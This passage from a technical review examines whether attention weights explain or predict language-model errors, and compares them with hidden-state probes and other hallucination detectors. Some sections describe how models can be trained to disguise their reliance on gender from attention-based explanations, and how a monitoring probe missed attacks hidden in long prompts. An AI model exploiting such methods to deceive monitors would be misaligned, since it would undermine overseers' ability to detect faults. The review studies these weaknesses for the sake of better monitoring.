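| Gender of a person in a biography | "she", "he" and similar | 72.8% | 100% (80.8%) | 99.9% (under 0.001%) |
| Tone of a film review with an unrelated sentence added | The whole review | 50.4% | 90.8% (59.0%) | 90.9% (under 0.01%) |

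On the film-review task, the model can only guess without the review, so its 90.9% accuracy shows that it still used the review. The smaller classifiers did not always stay as accurate as before. On the same task, the BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6%.

The models still used the pronouns despite the penalty. When Pruthi and colleagues set the BiLSTM's remaining attention to pronouns to zero, it still identified gender correctly in over 99% of biographies, because it had already copied the information into the hidden states of neighbouring words. A model that could not copy information between words fell to about 50% in the same test. It had instead lengthened the pronouns' vectors to make up for their small weights. These tests cover only the smaller models, so it is less clear how BERT used the pronouns.

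Pruthi and colleagues also showed heatmaps from the physician-or-surgeon BiLSTMs to three graduate students. The students thought that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original weights and 0% when they saw the misleading ones, although the model still used gender. The study was small, but the students agreed with each other almost perfectly.

### The reply and the concessions

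Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object mainly to the altered weights that Jain and Wallace used. A model learns its attention layer together with its other parts, so replacing the learned weights with outside ones creates a combination that training never produced. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, and a classifier that combines 179 weights into one number can reach the same number in many ways.

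Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. They retrained the models with all attention weights fixed to be equal and compared F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the sports posts. If a model does well with equal weights, altering the weights can hardly change its predictions. They wrote that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes task, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention did contribute there.

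Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. It varied surprisingly little for film-review sentences but a great deal for hospital notes of patients without diabetes. The very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those notes are therefore less remarkable.

Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete model to make the same predictions as the original with attention as different as possible. This corrects the flaw they had criticised, because the model computes the new weights itself. On full-length film reviews, one such model reached an F1 of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. Its attention diverged from the original's by an average of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69. They conclude that attention is easy to manipulate on most of their tasks, but that Jain and Wallace's method exaggerated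 how easy.

Finally, they tested whether the weights are useful outside the model that computed them. They built a classifier that processes each word separately and combines the words with weights taken from elsewhere. The figures are F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
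| Learned by the word-by-word classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to have different attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

In every task, the word-by-word classifier did better with the original BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. On both kinds of film review, it did worse with the deliberately different weights than with equal weights. The original weights must therefore contain information about which words matter. This isn't evidence that they are faithful, because weights can help another model find informative words even if the first model relied on something else.

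The two sides disagreed about less than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter find the weak correlations between attention and gradients convincing, and accept that researchers looking for the one faithful explanation of a prediction should hesitate to use attention. They defend heatmaps mainly as plausible explanations rather than faithful ones. Jain and Wallace accept that the model might be unlikely to compute their altered weights, that several explanations of a prediction may be valid, and that gradients are not a definitive measure of importance. They also warn that other kinds of attention might behave differently.

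This last concession matters for trust scores. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that the debate mostly involved BiLSTM classifiers with a single attention mechanism. Serrano and Smith say that the multi-head attention of transformers could be easier or harder to interpret.

### Why a large weight can have a small effect

Attention weight and influence can also differ for reasons specific to transformers. One is the length of the value vectors, which can outweigh the attention weights, as it did for "dogs" and "because" in the first worked example.

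*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured how much each token contributes to an attention head's output in BERT. The measure was ‖αf(x)‖, the length of the token's value vector after the head's output step, f(x), multiplied by its attention weight, α. Earlier research had found that BERT gives very large weights to the marker that separates two passages. The paper found that this marker contributes little, because its vector tends to be shortest where its weight is largest (the rank correlation is −0.69). For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, so weight and vector length do not generally cancel out. BERT also gives common words shorter vectors than rare ones, a difference that the attention weights hardly reflect.

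The length of a contribution is a better measure of its influence than the attention weight alone, but it is still incomplete. Two long contributions can cancel if they point in opposite directions, or a later layer may not use the direction they point in.

In a transformer, information also moves between tokens before a given head weights them. Suppose that in one layer "it" puts 70% of its attention on "vaccine", and in the next layer the last token puts a weight of 0.8 on "it" and 0.05 on "vaccine". Much of what the last token receives from "it" may have come from "vaccine", so the weight of 0.05 may understate how much "vaccine" matters. A model with 32 layers has a huge number of such indirect routes. Similar mixing weakened the results for BiLSTMs.

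Some information bypasses attention. Each token has a residual stream, the running total of everything the layers have added to its vector. Whatever is already in the stream passes to the next layer without any head attending to it. The feed-forward networks also add the facts they retrieve directly to the stream.

The extreme case is the attention sink, usually the first token of the text. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) examined five open models and found that the first token's value vector was typically 5% to 30% as long as other value vectors in the same head. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains the effect with a bound on a head's output, which can't be longer than the weighted average of the value vectors' lengths. If 90% of the weight goes to a vector of length 0.1 and 10% to vectors of length 1, the output's length is at most 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1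 × 1 = 0.19. A sink therefore lets a head leave the residual stream almost unchanged even though its weights must sum to 1.

The first word's meaning doesn't explain the sink's large weight, either. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) describes the first token's vector as empty of meaning by the time it acts as a sink. It also cites an experiment in which a token in the middle of a text became a sink once researchers stopped it from attending to earlier tokens.

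But a short vector can still be useful. According to *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), the sink adds roughly the same vector to the output at every token, and turning head outputs further towards that vector improved the performance of the models tested. Binkowski and colleagues also caution that sinks do not have short value vectors in some layers. A sink can therefore affect the computation, but its weight does not show which words of the text mattered.

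### Interventions on language models

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested whether articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model keep track of context because of the attention they receive. They changed the attention weights by adding a constant to these tokens' attention scores in every head before the softmax.

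The largest constant was 2, which multiplies a token's share by about 7.4 before the softmax divides by the total. At a distance of five tokens, attention to these words rose by 16% to 24%, and in Llama-3.2-1B it rose from 0.0112 to 0.0139. This did not change the performance of GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B. In OPT-1.3B, gains and losses cancelled out, and Llama-3.2-3B seemed to get slightly worse, though Dangal and Shakya ran that test only twice. Inserting commas at clause boundaries did improve predictions, so Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens help through their hidden states and not through the attention they receive.

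Dangal and Shakya checked the rise in attention only at short range, but the expected benefits failed to appear at distances of 40 to 90 tokens. Their experiment also pushed every head in the same direction, which could help in some heads and do harm in others. The results refute the simple idea that more attention means more influence, but particular weights in particular heads could still matter.

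Interventions on whole attention heads show that some heads strongly affect the model's answer. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off heads that an earlier intervention had linked to working out an abstract rule, and the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. They had to switch off almost all the other heads in the same layers to get the same effect. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) also found heads whose removal made the correct answer more likely.

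The size of a head's attention weights is a poor guide to how important the head is. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which heads that put large weights on neighbouring words were among the least important, while heads for rare words had smaller weights but were essential for unusual inputs.

Switching off a head removes its whole output, not only its weights, so a large effect is evidence that the head matters, but not that a person can read the model's reasons from the attention map. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, shows that even strong evidence that a head matters can reveal little about what it does. In Qwen2.5-7B, five heads seemed responsible for arithmetic with clock times. Removing them damaged those answers about four times as much as any other kind, and restoring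 the leading head's output while the model read the question repaired 82% of the damage caused by removing that head.

If that head carried the instruction to add, copying its output from an addition question into a subtraction question should make the model add. The copy raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but copying from another subtraction question raised it by 1.34, so the head was carrying something broader than the choice of operation. Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Quirke found no head that clearly transferred a computation, although the full test covered only about half of the planned combinations of model and task.

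*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes an easy mistake in programming the removal of a head, which is to set numbers to zero after the layer has mixed its heads. This removes part of every head instead of the whole of one. With the mistake fixed, five of the 144 heads in GPT-2's smallest version affected a copying task more than comparison heads did, on data not used to select them. It remained uncertain whether they serve only that task. Claims about specialised heads, such as those He and colleagues cite in support of A-Trust, need this kind of control. Noël's suggestion that induction heads produce the signal in proofs, which no removal experiment supports, needs it too.

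Attention weights alone therefore do not establish what caused a language model's output, which was the main lesson of the 2019 work. The finding that very different weights can give the same prediction may apply less well to language models, because choosing among many thousands of possible tokens at each step constrains the weights far more than choosing between "positive" and "negative". Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that even in the original experiments, shuffled weights were much less likely to preserve the answers to questions about CNN articles, where there are many possible answers.

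### What the argument means for trust scores

These results show that we can't infer why a model wrote something from where it attended. Attention patterns could still predict errors, which is all a probe needs. Jain and Wallace's altered weights undermine an explanation because the model would have made the same prediction with them. But a probe receives only the weights the model actually computes, and it works if those weights differ between sound and faulty texts.

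Attention weights that have almost no effect on a model's answer can still be informative, because they depend on the model's hidden states. Kobayashi and colleagues discuss an earlier hypothesis that BERT gives the separator token a large weight when a head finds nothing relevant in the text. If language models use the first token in the same way, heavy attention to it could mean that the model lacks the information it needs. That attention would then predict a hallucination even though it contributes almost nothing to the answer.

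Wiegreffe and Pinter's word-by-word classifier is the closest thing in the dispute to an attention probe, since it also uses another model's attention weights as information. Those weights helped it identify a diagnosis or the tone of a review, which is a different task from judging whether a text is true.

A probe that predicts well on one set of texts can still miss an error if the error does not affect the features the probe uses. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a model told not to use a particular word. In the hardest cases, the word's mention in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model broke the rule and 0.012 when it obeyed, and the words "Do not" received 0.006 either way. These averages over heads and layers neither explain nor predict the failures. A probe that kept the heads separate might do better.

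Pruthi and colleagues' training method threatens prediction more directly because it changes the weights the model produces. A probe that learned to detect reliance on gender from attention to pronouns would fail on the retrained BERT, which gives pronouns less than 0.001% of its attention but still uses them as much as before. A developer who trained a model to get good attention-based trust scores could cause the same failure unintentionally.

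Even a probe that keeps working gives its user little help in correcting an error. Suppose a summary gets a score of 0.9 for contextual hallucination. The model may have overlooked the relevant paragraph, misread it, or relied instead on something it had learned in training. A shorter document might fix the first problem and further training might fix the last, but the user can't tell from the score which problem occurred. Scoring short passages can narrow down where the error is, but not why it occurred.

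For the same reason, a good score does not show how to fix a model's errors. Chuang and colleagues reduced hallucinations by choosing among drafts according to their lookback ratios, which requires only that the ratios predict accuracy. Forcing a model to attend more to the document would work only if attention also improved accuracy, and Dangal and Shakya's results are a reason not to assume that it does.

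A score without reasons is also hard to contest. If a filter blocks a message, a developer may be tempted to explain the decision to the sender by highlighting the words with the largest weights. When Pruthi and colleagues asked participants how well such highlights captured what drove the predictions, the misleading highlights scored 2.67 out of 4 and the original ones 3.00. The sender would probably be almost as convinced by a false reason as by a true one.

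## The case for scoring outputs by other signals

If attention weights predict faults, a filter can use them without treating them as the model's reasons. They should then be compared with other signals that predict faults, several of which need less access to the model or seem to predict better.

### The rival signals

The closest alternative to attention weights is the hidden state. A hidden-state probe is a classifier trained on a token's vector at one layer, or on an average over several tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, each vector has 4,096 entries. A layer computes its attention weights from the hidden states that enter it, so these vectors together contain the information in the weights, along with what earlier feed-forward networks have added. The model computes the vectors anyway, but reading them requires access to its internals, and saving them takes time. In *EnsemHalDet* (Miyazato, Kitada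 and Harada, 2026), collecting hidden states from every layer of a model that answers questions about images raised the time per answer from 2.5 to 4.6 seconds.

Token probabilities take the least computation to obtain, and some commercial services return them with the text. Besides perplexity, researchers use token entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over all possible next tokens. Both can be high when the model is uncertain about wording rather than facts. For example, token entropy is high when a model splits its probability between "car" and "automobile", even though both words give the same answer.

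Semantic entropy avoids this by sampling several answers to the same question and grouping those with the same meaning. Suppose a model answers "Paris", "It was Paris", "Paris, France", "Lyon" and "In Lyon". The two groups hold 60% and 40% of the answers, so the entropy is −0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4 = 0.67. If all five answers meant Paris, the entropy would be 0 regardless of wording. The method needs only the text of the answers, but generating five takes five times as much compute as generating one, and a model that keeps repeating the same misconception also gets 0. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) replaces the repeated sampling with a probe trained to predict semantic entropy from hidden states, which is somewhat less accurate.

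An LLM judge also needs only the text, but it runs a whole model for every check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) estimates that a judge as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost of the service. A variant that takes less compute asks the monitored model to state its confidence along with its answer.

Unlike these signals, an external verifier can supply facts that the model never learned. It splits a text into separate claims and searches for evidence on each. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, point out that one sentence may contain tens of claims and that checking each takes several searches and model calls, which is too slow to monitor a text while the model writes it. A-Trust limits these checks by sending only borderline factual cases to its search-connected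 verifier.

### Comparisons on the same models

Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2024) made an early comparison of four signals in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*. They recorded each signal just before a model wrote the first token of its answer, and trained a separate classifier on each. Input attributions use gradients to estimate how much each token of the question mattered. The activations come from the last layer's feed-forward network. These are the AUROCs for Falcon-40B, the largest of their six models.

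| Questions | Input attributions | Output probabilities | Attention | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Capitals | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Founders | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Birthplaces | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Attention and activations did about equally well, and both beat output probabilities. A classifier that received all four signals did no better than classifiers that received one each. SelfCheckGPT, a method that compares repeated samples, scored between 0.43 and 0.58 on all six models. Snyder and colleagues ran it mostly at a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer every time, but it did no better in a preliminary test with more varied samples.

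The classifier in the attention column probably received the attention layer's output, which also depends on the value vectors, rather than the attention weights themselves. This is likely because a longer question has more weights, and Snyder and colleagues gave only the attributions to a network that accepts inputs of varying length. Miyazato and colleagues also used the outputs of attention heads, and found that hidden states did better in most of their comparisons.

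*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* compares hidden states with attention weights and reports a large lead for hidden states. On FEVER claims, its linear hidden-state probes reached AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96 across three models, compared with 0.58 to 0.69 for the entropy of the attention weights. Attention did better on HaluEval-QA, at 0.87 to 0.94, where each question comes with a passage that contains the answer, but the probes still scored higher, at nearly 1.

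The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on labelled examples, while the attention entropy is a single untrained number averaged over all heads in a layer. It is even less fair to repeated sampling, which never scored above 0.54. The datasets pair each question with a ready-made right answer and a wrong one. Sampling depends only on the question, so it cannot distinguish between the two answers, and the paper attributes the low scores to this mismatch.

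Hidden states may work so well because the signal in them is simple. In a similar paired set-up, *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) found that hallucinated answers differ from correct ones mostly by a shift of the average hidden state in one direction. Removing that direction reduced detection to chance. An ordinary logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.952 and matched or beat twelve more complicated probes.

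Obeso and colleagues tested hidden states on text that the models wrote themselves, including long answers that mix true and false details. They had Anthropic's Claude search the web and label every name, date and citation, then trained a linear probe to estimate the risk that each token belonged to a fabricated item. The AUROCs below are for Llama-3.3-70B. The probe was not trained on the medical or mathematical questions.

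| Text | Perplexity | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 |
| Long medical answers | 0.645 | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 |
| TriviaQA answers | 0.812 | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 |
| MATH solutions | 0.780 | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 |

The probe's lead is largest on long answers, but token entropy beat the linear probe on TriviaQA with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B (0.938 against 0.918). The probe also isn't reliable enough to act alone. At a false positive rate of 10%, it detected 65% of the fabricated items in long factual answers. A version that also makes small adjustments to the model's own weights detected 72%. Obeso and colleagues then used a probe to stop the model and replace its answer with "I don't know". Reducing hallucinations by a useful amount this way also meant losing about half of the correct answers,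 and they consider the system too unreliable for deployment.

### Probes in a deployed model

Google now uses hidden-state probes to monitor Gemini for misuse, and Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that their experiments informed those probes. The probes in their experiments were designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, so the results show how much computation a probe needs and how well it works on new kinds of text, but not whether it can detect falsehoods.

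They measured each method by a weighted error rate in which a false alarm on an ordinary request counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Their chosen probe had an error rate of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash as an LLM judge and 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a judge. They also tried using the probe for clear cases and sending the uncertain 8% to Flash. This combination had a lower error rate than Flash alone, although the uncertainty in these estimates is large.

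The probes made more errors on text unlike their training data. A linear probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long ones, because it averages its scores over all tokens. Suppose ten tokens of an attack score 5 each and 9,990 tokens of harmless code score −1. The average is −0.99, almost the same as for harmless code alone. The chosen probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which would be 5 here. It missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts.

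Kramár and colleagues call several of their designs "attention probes". These probes learn their own weights for combining hidden states and do not use the monitored model's attention weights, so their success is evidence for using hidden states.

### HeadEntropy

The best argument for attention over hidden states is that it may cope better with new kinds of text. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, provide the broadest test of this so far, on five models and five datasets. Their method, HeadEntropy, measures how widely a head spreads its attention. For one token whose attention weights are p₁ to pₙ, the measure is

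1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

The measure is 0 when one token has all the weight and rises to 1 − 1/n when all n tokens share it equally. Weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1 − 0.52 = 0.48, and four equal weights give 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

Ostmeier and colleagues chose this formula because it shows how easily further training could change the weights. The softmax computes a weight as p = eˣ / (eˣ + R), where x is that token's attention score and R is the sum of the exponentials for all the other tokens. Differentiating with respect to x gives the rate at which the weight changes when its score changes:

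eˣR / (eˣ + R)² = p(1 − p)

A weight of 0.7 changes at a rate of 0.21, and a weight of 0.1 at a rate of 0.09. Adding up the rates for all tokens gives

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = Σ pᵢ − Σ pᵢ² = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

because the weights sum to 1. In the example, the total is 0.21 + 3 × 0.09 = 0.48, as before.

Small changes in a head's scores therefore have much less effect on its attention when that attention is concentrated than when it is diffuse. Ostmeier and colleagues hypothesise that training settles the attention patterns behind facts the model has learned well. On this hypothesis, an answer that relies on diffuse patterns that training would still change is more likely to be wrong, because the model is less likely to have learned the underlying facts. The method averages the measure over the answer's tokens and then over all heads, and treats a high average as a sign that the answer may be wrong. It needs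 no labelled examples because the hypothesis already determines whether a high score should count for or against an answer.

A test of the hypothesis used five copies of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, saved at different points during its training. It measured how the probability of the right answer to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions changed from one copy to the next. For the tenth of questions where that probability rose most, attention became more concentrated than for the middle 80% in all four intervals. The effect was tiny, with a pooled change of 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1. For questions where the right answer became less likely, attention changed about as much as in the middle group.

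The link between diffuse attention and missing knowledge is therefore only suggestive. Ostmeier and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a real training update also depends on the gradient that reaches the head, which they did not measure. Attention sinks weaken the link further. A head that puts 90% of its weight on the first token scores at most 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 and counts as settled, even if it puts that weight there for every text and has learned nothing about the question.

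### Familiar and new datasets

Ostmeier and colleagues compared HeadEntropy with other scores that need no training. HotpotQA questions require facts from several passages, and MedMCQA contains multiple-choice medical questions. The stated confidence is a number from 0 to 100 that the model gives with its answer. The attention score, from *LLM-Check*, is based on each token's attention to itself. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the models.

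| Score | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MedMCQA | FEVER | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeadEntropy | 0.693 | 0.668 | 0.806 | 0.632 | 0.879 | 0.736 |
| Attention score | 0.659 | 0.616 | 0.721 | 0.549 | 0.882 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 0.657 | 0.621 | 0.689 | 0.619 | 0.688 | 0.655 |
| Token entropy | 0.609 | 0.657 | 0.684 | 0.578 | 0.700 | 0.646 |
| Average lookback ratio | 0.719 | 0.596 | 0.596 | 0.645 | 0.376 | 0.586 |

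HeadEntropy has the best average and comes first or second on every dataset. The lookback ratio shows why it matters to fix a score's direction in advance. A high ratio should indicate a well-grounded answer, but on MATH its AUROC is 0.376, so wrong answers tended to have higher ratios than correct ones.

Training helps both attention and hidden states when the test questions come from the same dataset as the training questions. In that setting, a probe on HeadEntropy's separate heads averages 0.867 and a hidden-state probe averages 0.868. The two differ much more when Ostmeier and colleagues train a probe on one dataset and test it on another. The attention probe's score then drops by 0.131, the lookback probe's by 0.176, and the hidden-state probe's by 0.299. On new data, the trained HeadEntropy probe is no better than the untrained average, so labelled examples are worth collecting only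 if they resemble the texts that the filter will score.

A likely reason is that hidden states record what a text is about in far more detail than attention weights do. A probe with thousands of inputs can learn which subjects the model tends to get wrong in one dataset, which doesn't help it on another. Van Dijk similarly argues that hidden-state probes tend to capture task-specific correlations rather than a general signal of confidence. Chuang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they scored short windows of text.

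The size of the gap is less certain. Ostmeier and colleagues took hidden states only from the final layer, whereas *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* found the strongest signal near the middle of Llama and Mistral, so a probe on a middle layer might have transferred better. Ostmeier and colleagues also give two figures for the hidden-state probe on new data, 0.739 in the main text and 0.62 in an appendix. The higher figure is probably a mistake. The main text gives 0.2% as the gap between that figure and the untrained average, but elsewhere gives the same 0.2% as the gap between the untrained average and HeadEntropy's own transferred probe. A loss of 0.299 from 0.868 would also leave 0.569, which is closer to 0.62 than to 0.739.

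Hidden-state probes can also transfer well. Obeso and colleagues trained one on a mixture of long answers and trivia questions, and it still had an AUROC of 0.86 on mathematics. Probes they trained on trivia questions alone scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. Varied training data may therefore remove much of attention's advantage, although a developer has to pay for the extra labels.

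### Where HeadEntropy fails

FEVER is the dataset closest to the work of a factual filter, because the model has to decide whether evidence supports a claim. HeadEntropy's AUROC on FEVER is only 0.632, and the best of the other untrained scores, the lookback ratio, reaches only 0.645. The hidden-state probes that scored above 0.9 on FEVER had an easier task, because they learned from labelled FEVER claims and predicted whether the claim was true, not whether the model had judged it correctly.

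The results also vary a great deal between models.

| Score | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeadEntropy | 0.815 | 0.821 | 0.800 | 0.733 | 0.536 |
| Token entropy | 0.580 | 0.628 | 0.576 | 0.706 | 0.723 |
| Stated confidence | 0.708 | 0.762 | 0.613 | 0.645 | 0.543 |

In Ostmeier and colleagues' table, HeadEntropy's AUROC varies by 0.29 across models, twice as much as token entropy's, although they write that HeadEntropy varies least. Three of the five models belong to the Qwen3 family, where HeadEntropy does best. If each family counted equally, HeadEntropy would average 0.69 and token entropy 0.67, so most of HeadEntropy's lead comes from Qwen3.

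HeadEntropy is barely better than chance on Llama-3.1-8B, which is also A-Trust's default reader model. However, a probe trained on the same model's separate heads reached 0.879 on TriviaQA, so the signal is probably present in some heads and lost in the average. Ostmeier and colleagues note that the signal is strongest in models that write out their reasoning before answering, which Llama-3.1-8B does not do, but they don't establish the cause.

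### Getting access to attention weights

Users of a closed model usually cannot apply HeadEntropy or any other attention measure to it. Miyazato and colleagues note that hidden-state probes have the same limit. This favours token probabilities, repeated sampling, LLM judges and external verifiers. But developers can attach probes to their own models, as Google did with Gemini.

An outsider can probe an open reader model instead. *Grounding Probes* (2026) does this with the reader's hidden states, and some of the answers it scores come from closed models. Each probe works with only one reader, but preparing a probe for another reader takes less than an hour on one A100 GPU. Obeso and colleagues found that probes usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 of AUROC when they scored another model's text. All the probes did worse on text from larger models. A small reader may not know enough to recognise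 that an unfamiliar statement is true.

*FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev et al., 2026) compares attention, hidden states and LLM judges as ways to decide whether a supplied text supports another model's answer. The attention and hidden states came from four Qwen3 "reader" models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The 4-billion-parameter reader had a higher F1 than the best of nine LLM judges on two of three collections, although those judges had 4 to 9 billion parameters and larger ones might do better. Training a probe on a reader also worked better than prompting the same model to act as a judge. A model's internal states can therefore contain information about whether an answer is supported that is missing from its response to a prompt.

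Attention was more useful as a supplement than as a replacement. These F1 scores are for the smallest reader, with seven attention features and 64 hidden-state features.

| Collection | Attention | Hidden states | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth (questions) | 0.573 | 0.557 | 0.637 |
| HaluBench | 0.615 | 0.697 | 0.698 |
| TRIVIA+ | 0.531 | 0.627 | 0.613 |

On RAGTruth, hidden states and attention together did better than either one alone. On the other collections, hidden states did much better than attention, and adding attention did not help. Across all 12 combinations of reader and collection, attention features significantly improved F1 in six and never significantly lowered it.

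Even people with full access to a model may be unable to read its attention maps, because most fast implementations never store them in full. They use methods such as FlashAttention, which save memory by processing the scores in small blocks and keeping only running totals. Volodichev and colleagues calculate that the maps of one layer with 32 heads take up about a gigabyte for a text of 4,000 tokens, and tens of gigabytes for one of 16,000 to 32,000. Switching to a slower implementation makes the maps available, but the memory they need grows with the square of the text's length.

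Volodichev and colleagues solve this by adding a few running totals. For HeadEntropy's formula, suppose the exponentials of four scores are in the ratio 7 : 1 : 1 : 1. FlashAttention already computes their sum, 10, and the program also computes the sum of their squares, 49 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 52. The sum of the squared weights is then 52 / 10² = 0.52, and the measure is 1 − 0.52 = 0.48. The program gets this without storing any weights. It can compute the share of attention that goes to the prompt, which the lookback ratio needs, in the same way.

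SinkProbe requires a second pass over the scores because it uses the total attention that each token receives from later tokens, and a later token's weights are final only once the program has processed all of its scores. Measures that depend on the whole pattern of connections, such as the Fiedler value in Noël's study of proofs, still require the full attention map.

On Qwen3-8B, computing the numbers used by five published detectors added 16% to the processing time for a 2,000-token text and 1.4% for a 35,000-token text. Ostmeier and colleagues put HeadEntropy's overhead below 1%, but they assume that the attention weights are already available. The overhead of Volodichev and colleagues' method is still small compared with that of repeated sampling, but the method requires special software, whereas every implementation already produces the hidden states.

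In some recent models, an attention probe can use only some of the layers. The others replace attention with a recurrent computation, which carries forward a running summary of the text and has no attention weights. How much the probe would lose depends on which layers it can still use, since Ostmeier and colleagues found that the middle layers contributed most to HeadEntropy's predictions. A separate reader with ordinary attention would avoid the problem, and so would a hidden-state probe, because the recurrent layers still produce a vector for every token.

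## Whether the scores track trustworthiness or accidents of the data and the model

A probe with a high AUROC can distinguish violations from other texts, but it may not be detecting the fault that the labels are meant to mark. If the violations in a dataset also happen to be shorter, or come from a different author, the probe may learn to detect length or authorship instead. A-Trust is susceptible to this problem and, like any probe on attention weights, also depends on how one particular model arranges its heads.

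### Text length

A-Trust's formula implies that text length strongly affects the score, but He and colleagues do not examine this effect. The formula takes the geometric mean of the weights that a head gives to the message's tokens. Suppose a head gives 30% of its attention to the message and spreads it evenly. If the message has 6 tokens, each weight is 0.05, and so is the mean. If it has 150 tokens, the mean is 0.002, which is 25 times smaller even though the message receives the same total attention.

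More generally, for a message of n tokens that receives a share s of a head's attention,

g = (s / n) × e

where e measures evenness. It is 1 if all the tokens get equal weight and lower otherwise. The factor 1/n is the same in every head and layer, so it survives the averaging over layers and scales all 32 inputs together. A longer message usually draws a larger share of the attention, which offsets part of the effect, but s can't exceed 1.

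The examples that He and colleagues print differ greatly in length. The factual violation, "Kim Jong-il is alive", has four words, while the message without a violation, about giraffes, has about 140. A probe that measured only length would separate these two. Length is a less likely explanation for the relevance probe's results, because the printed irrelevant message has about 120 words.

The coefficients of the factual probe are also consistent with a length effect. He and colleagues report coefficients of 35.2, 40.0, 32.5, −33.0 and 20.7 for the five heads where they are largest. All five are highly significant, but a significance test doesn't show whether a head responds to falsehood or to something that accompanies it. If these five inputs rose from 0.002 to 0.05, as in the example, z would rise by about 4.6 and the odds of a violation would rise nearly 100-fold. The other 27 coefficients,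 which the paper does not list, could cancel this effect, but together the five largest push the probe towards calling short messages false, as a length effect would.

Length could also account for the observation that led to A-Trust. He and colleagues noticed that untrustworthy messages had higher attention scores than a benign one, and suggested that models attend more to uncertainty, conflicts or errors. If the benign message was longer, the formula would give it a lower score even if the model did not react to errors. They compared the messages in a shared context, but this does not rule out an effect of length.

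A length-matched test would settle much of this by comparing violations only with clean texts of similar length, such as 20 to 40 tokens, and computing the AUROC within each length band. Length could not explain the factual probe's success if the probe scored as well within bands as overall, but it would explain all of it if the AUROC fell to 0.5. The paper by He and colleagues reports neither this test nor the score of a classifier that receives only the length. Others could run both on the released data if some false messages are as long as some benign ones. Otherwise, the length-matched test would need new texts.

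*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) runs a similar test on a different detector, dividing the outputs into four equal groups by length. The detector's AUROC is between 0.955 and 0.980 in all four groups. It falls to 0.865 among the longest tenth of outputs, but that figure comes from only 31 outputs.

Another check is whether a score still correlates with answer length among equally correct answers. *The First Token Knows* (2026) does this for a confidence score based on the first token of an answer. With Llama on PopQA, a set of trivia questions, the score's correlation with length shrank from −0.16 to −0.02 after controlling for correctness, so most of the original correlation arose because wrong answers tended to be longer. On TriviaQA it shrank only from −0.23 to −0.18, so there the score depends somewhat on length itself.

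Response length is a strong predictor in several other datasets, and *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that it often matches more sophisticated detectors. In *HalluCXR* (2026), which tests models that interpret chest X-rays, a classifier given only response length reached an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's confidence and two facts about the question raised this only to 0.858.

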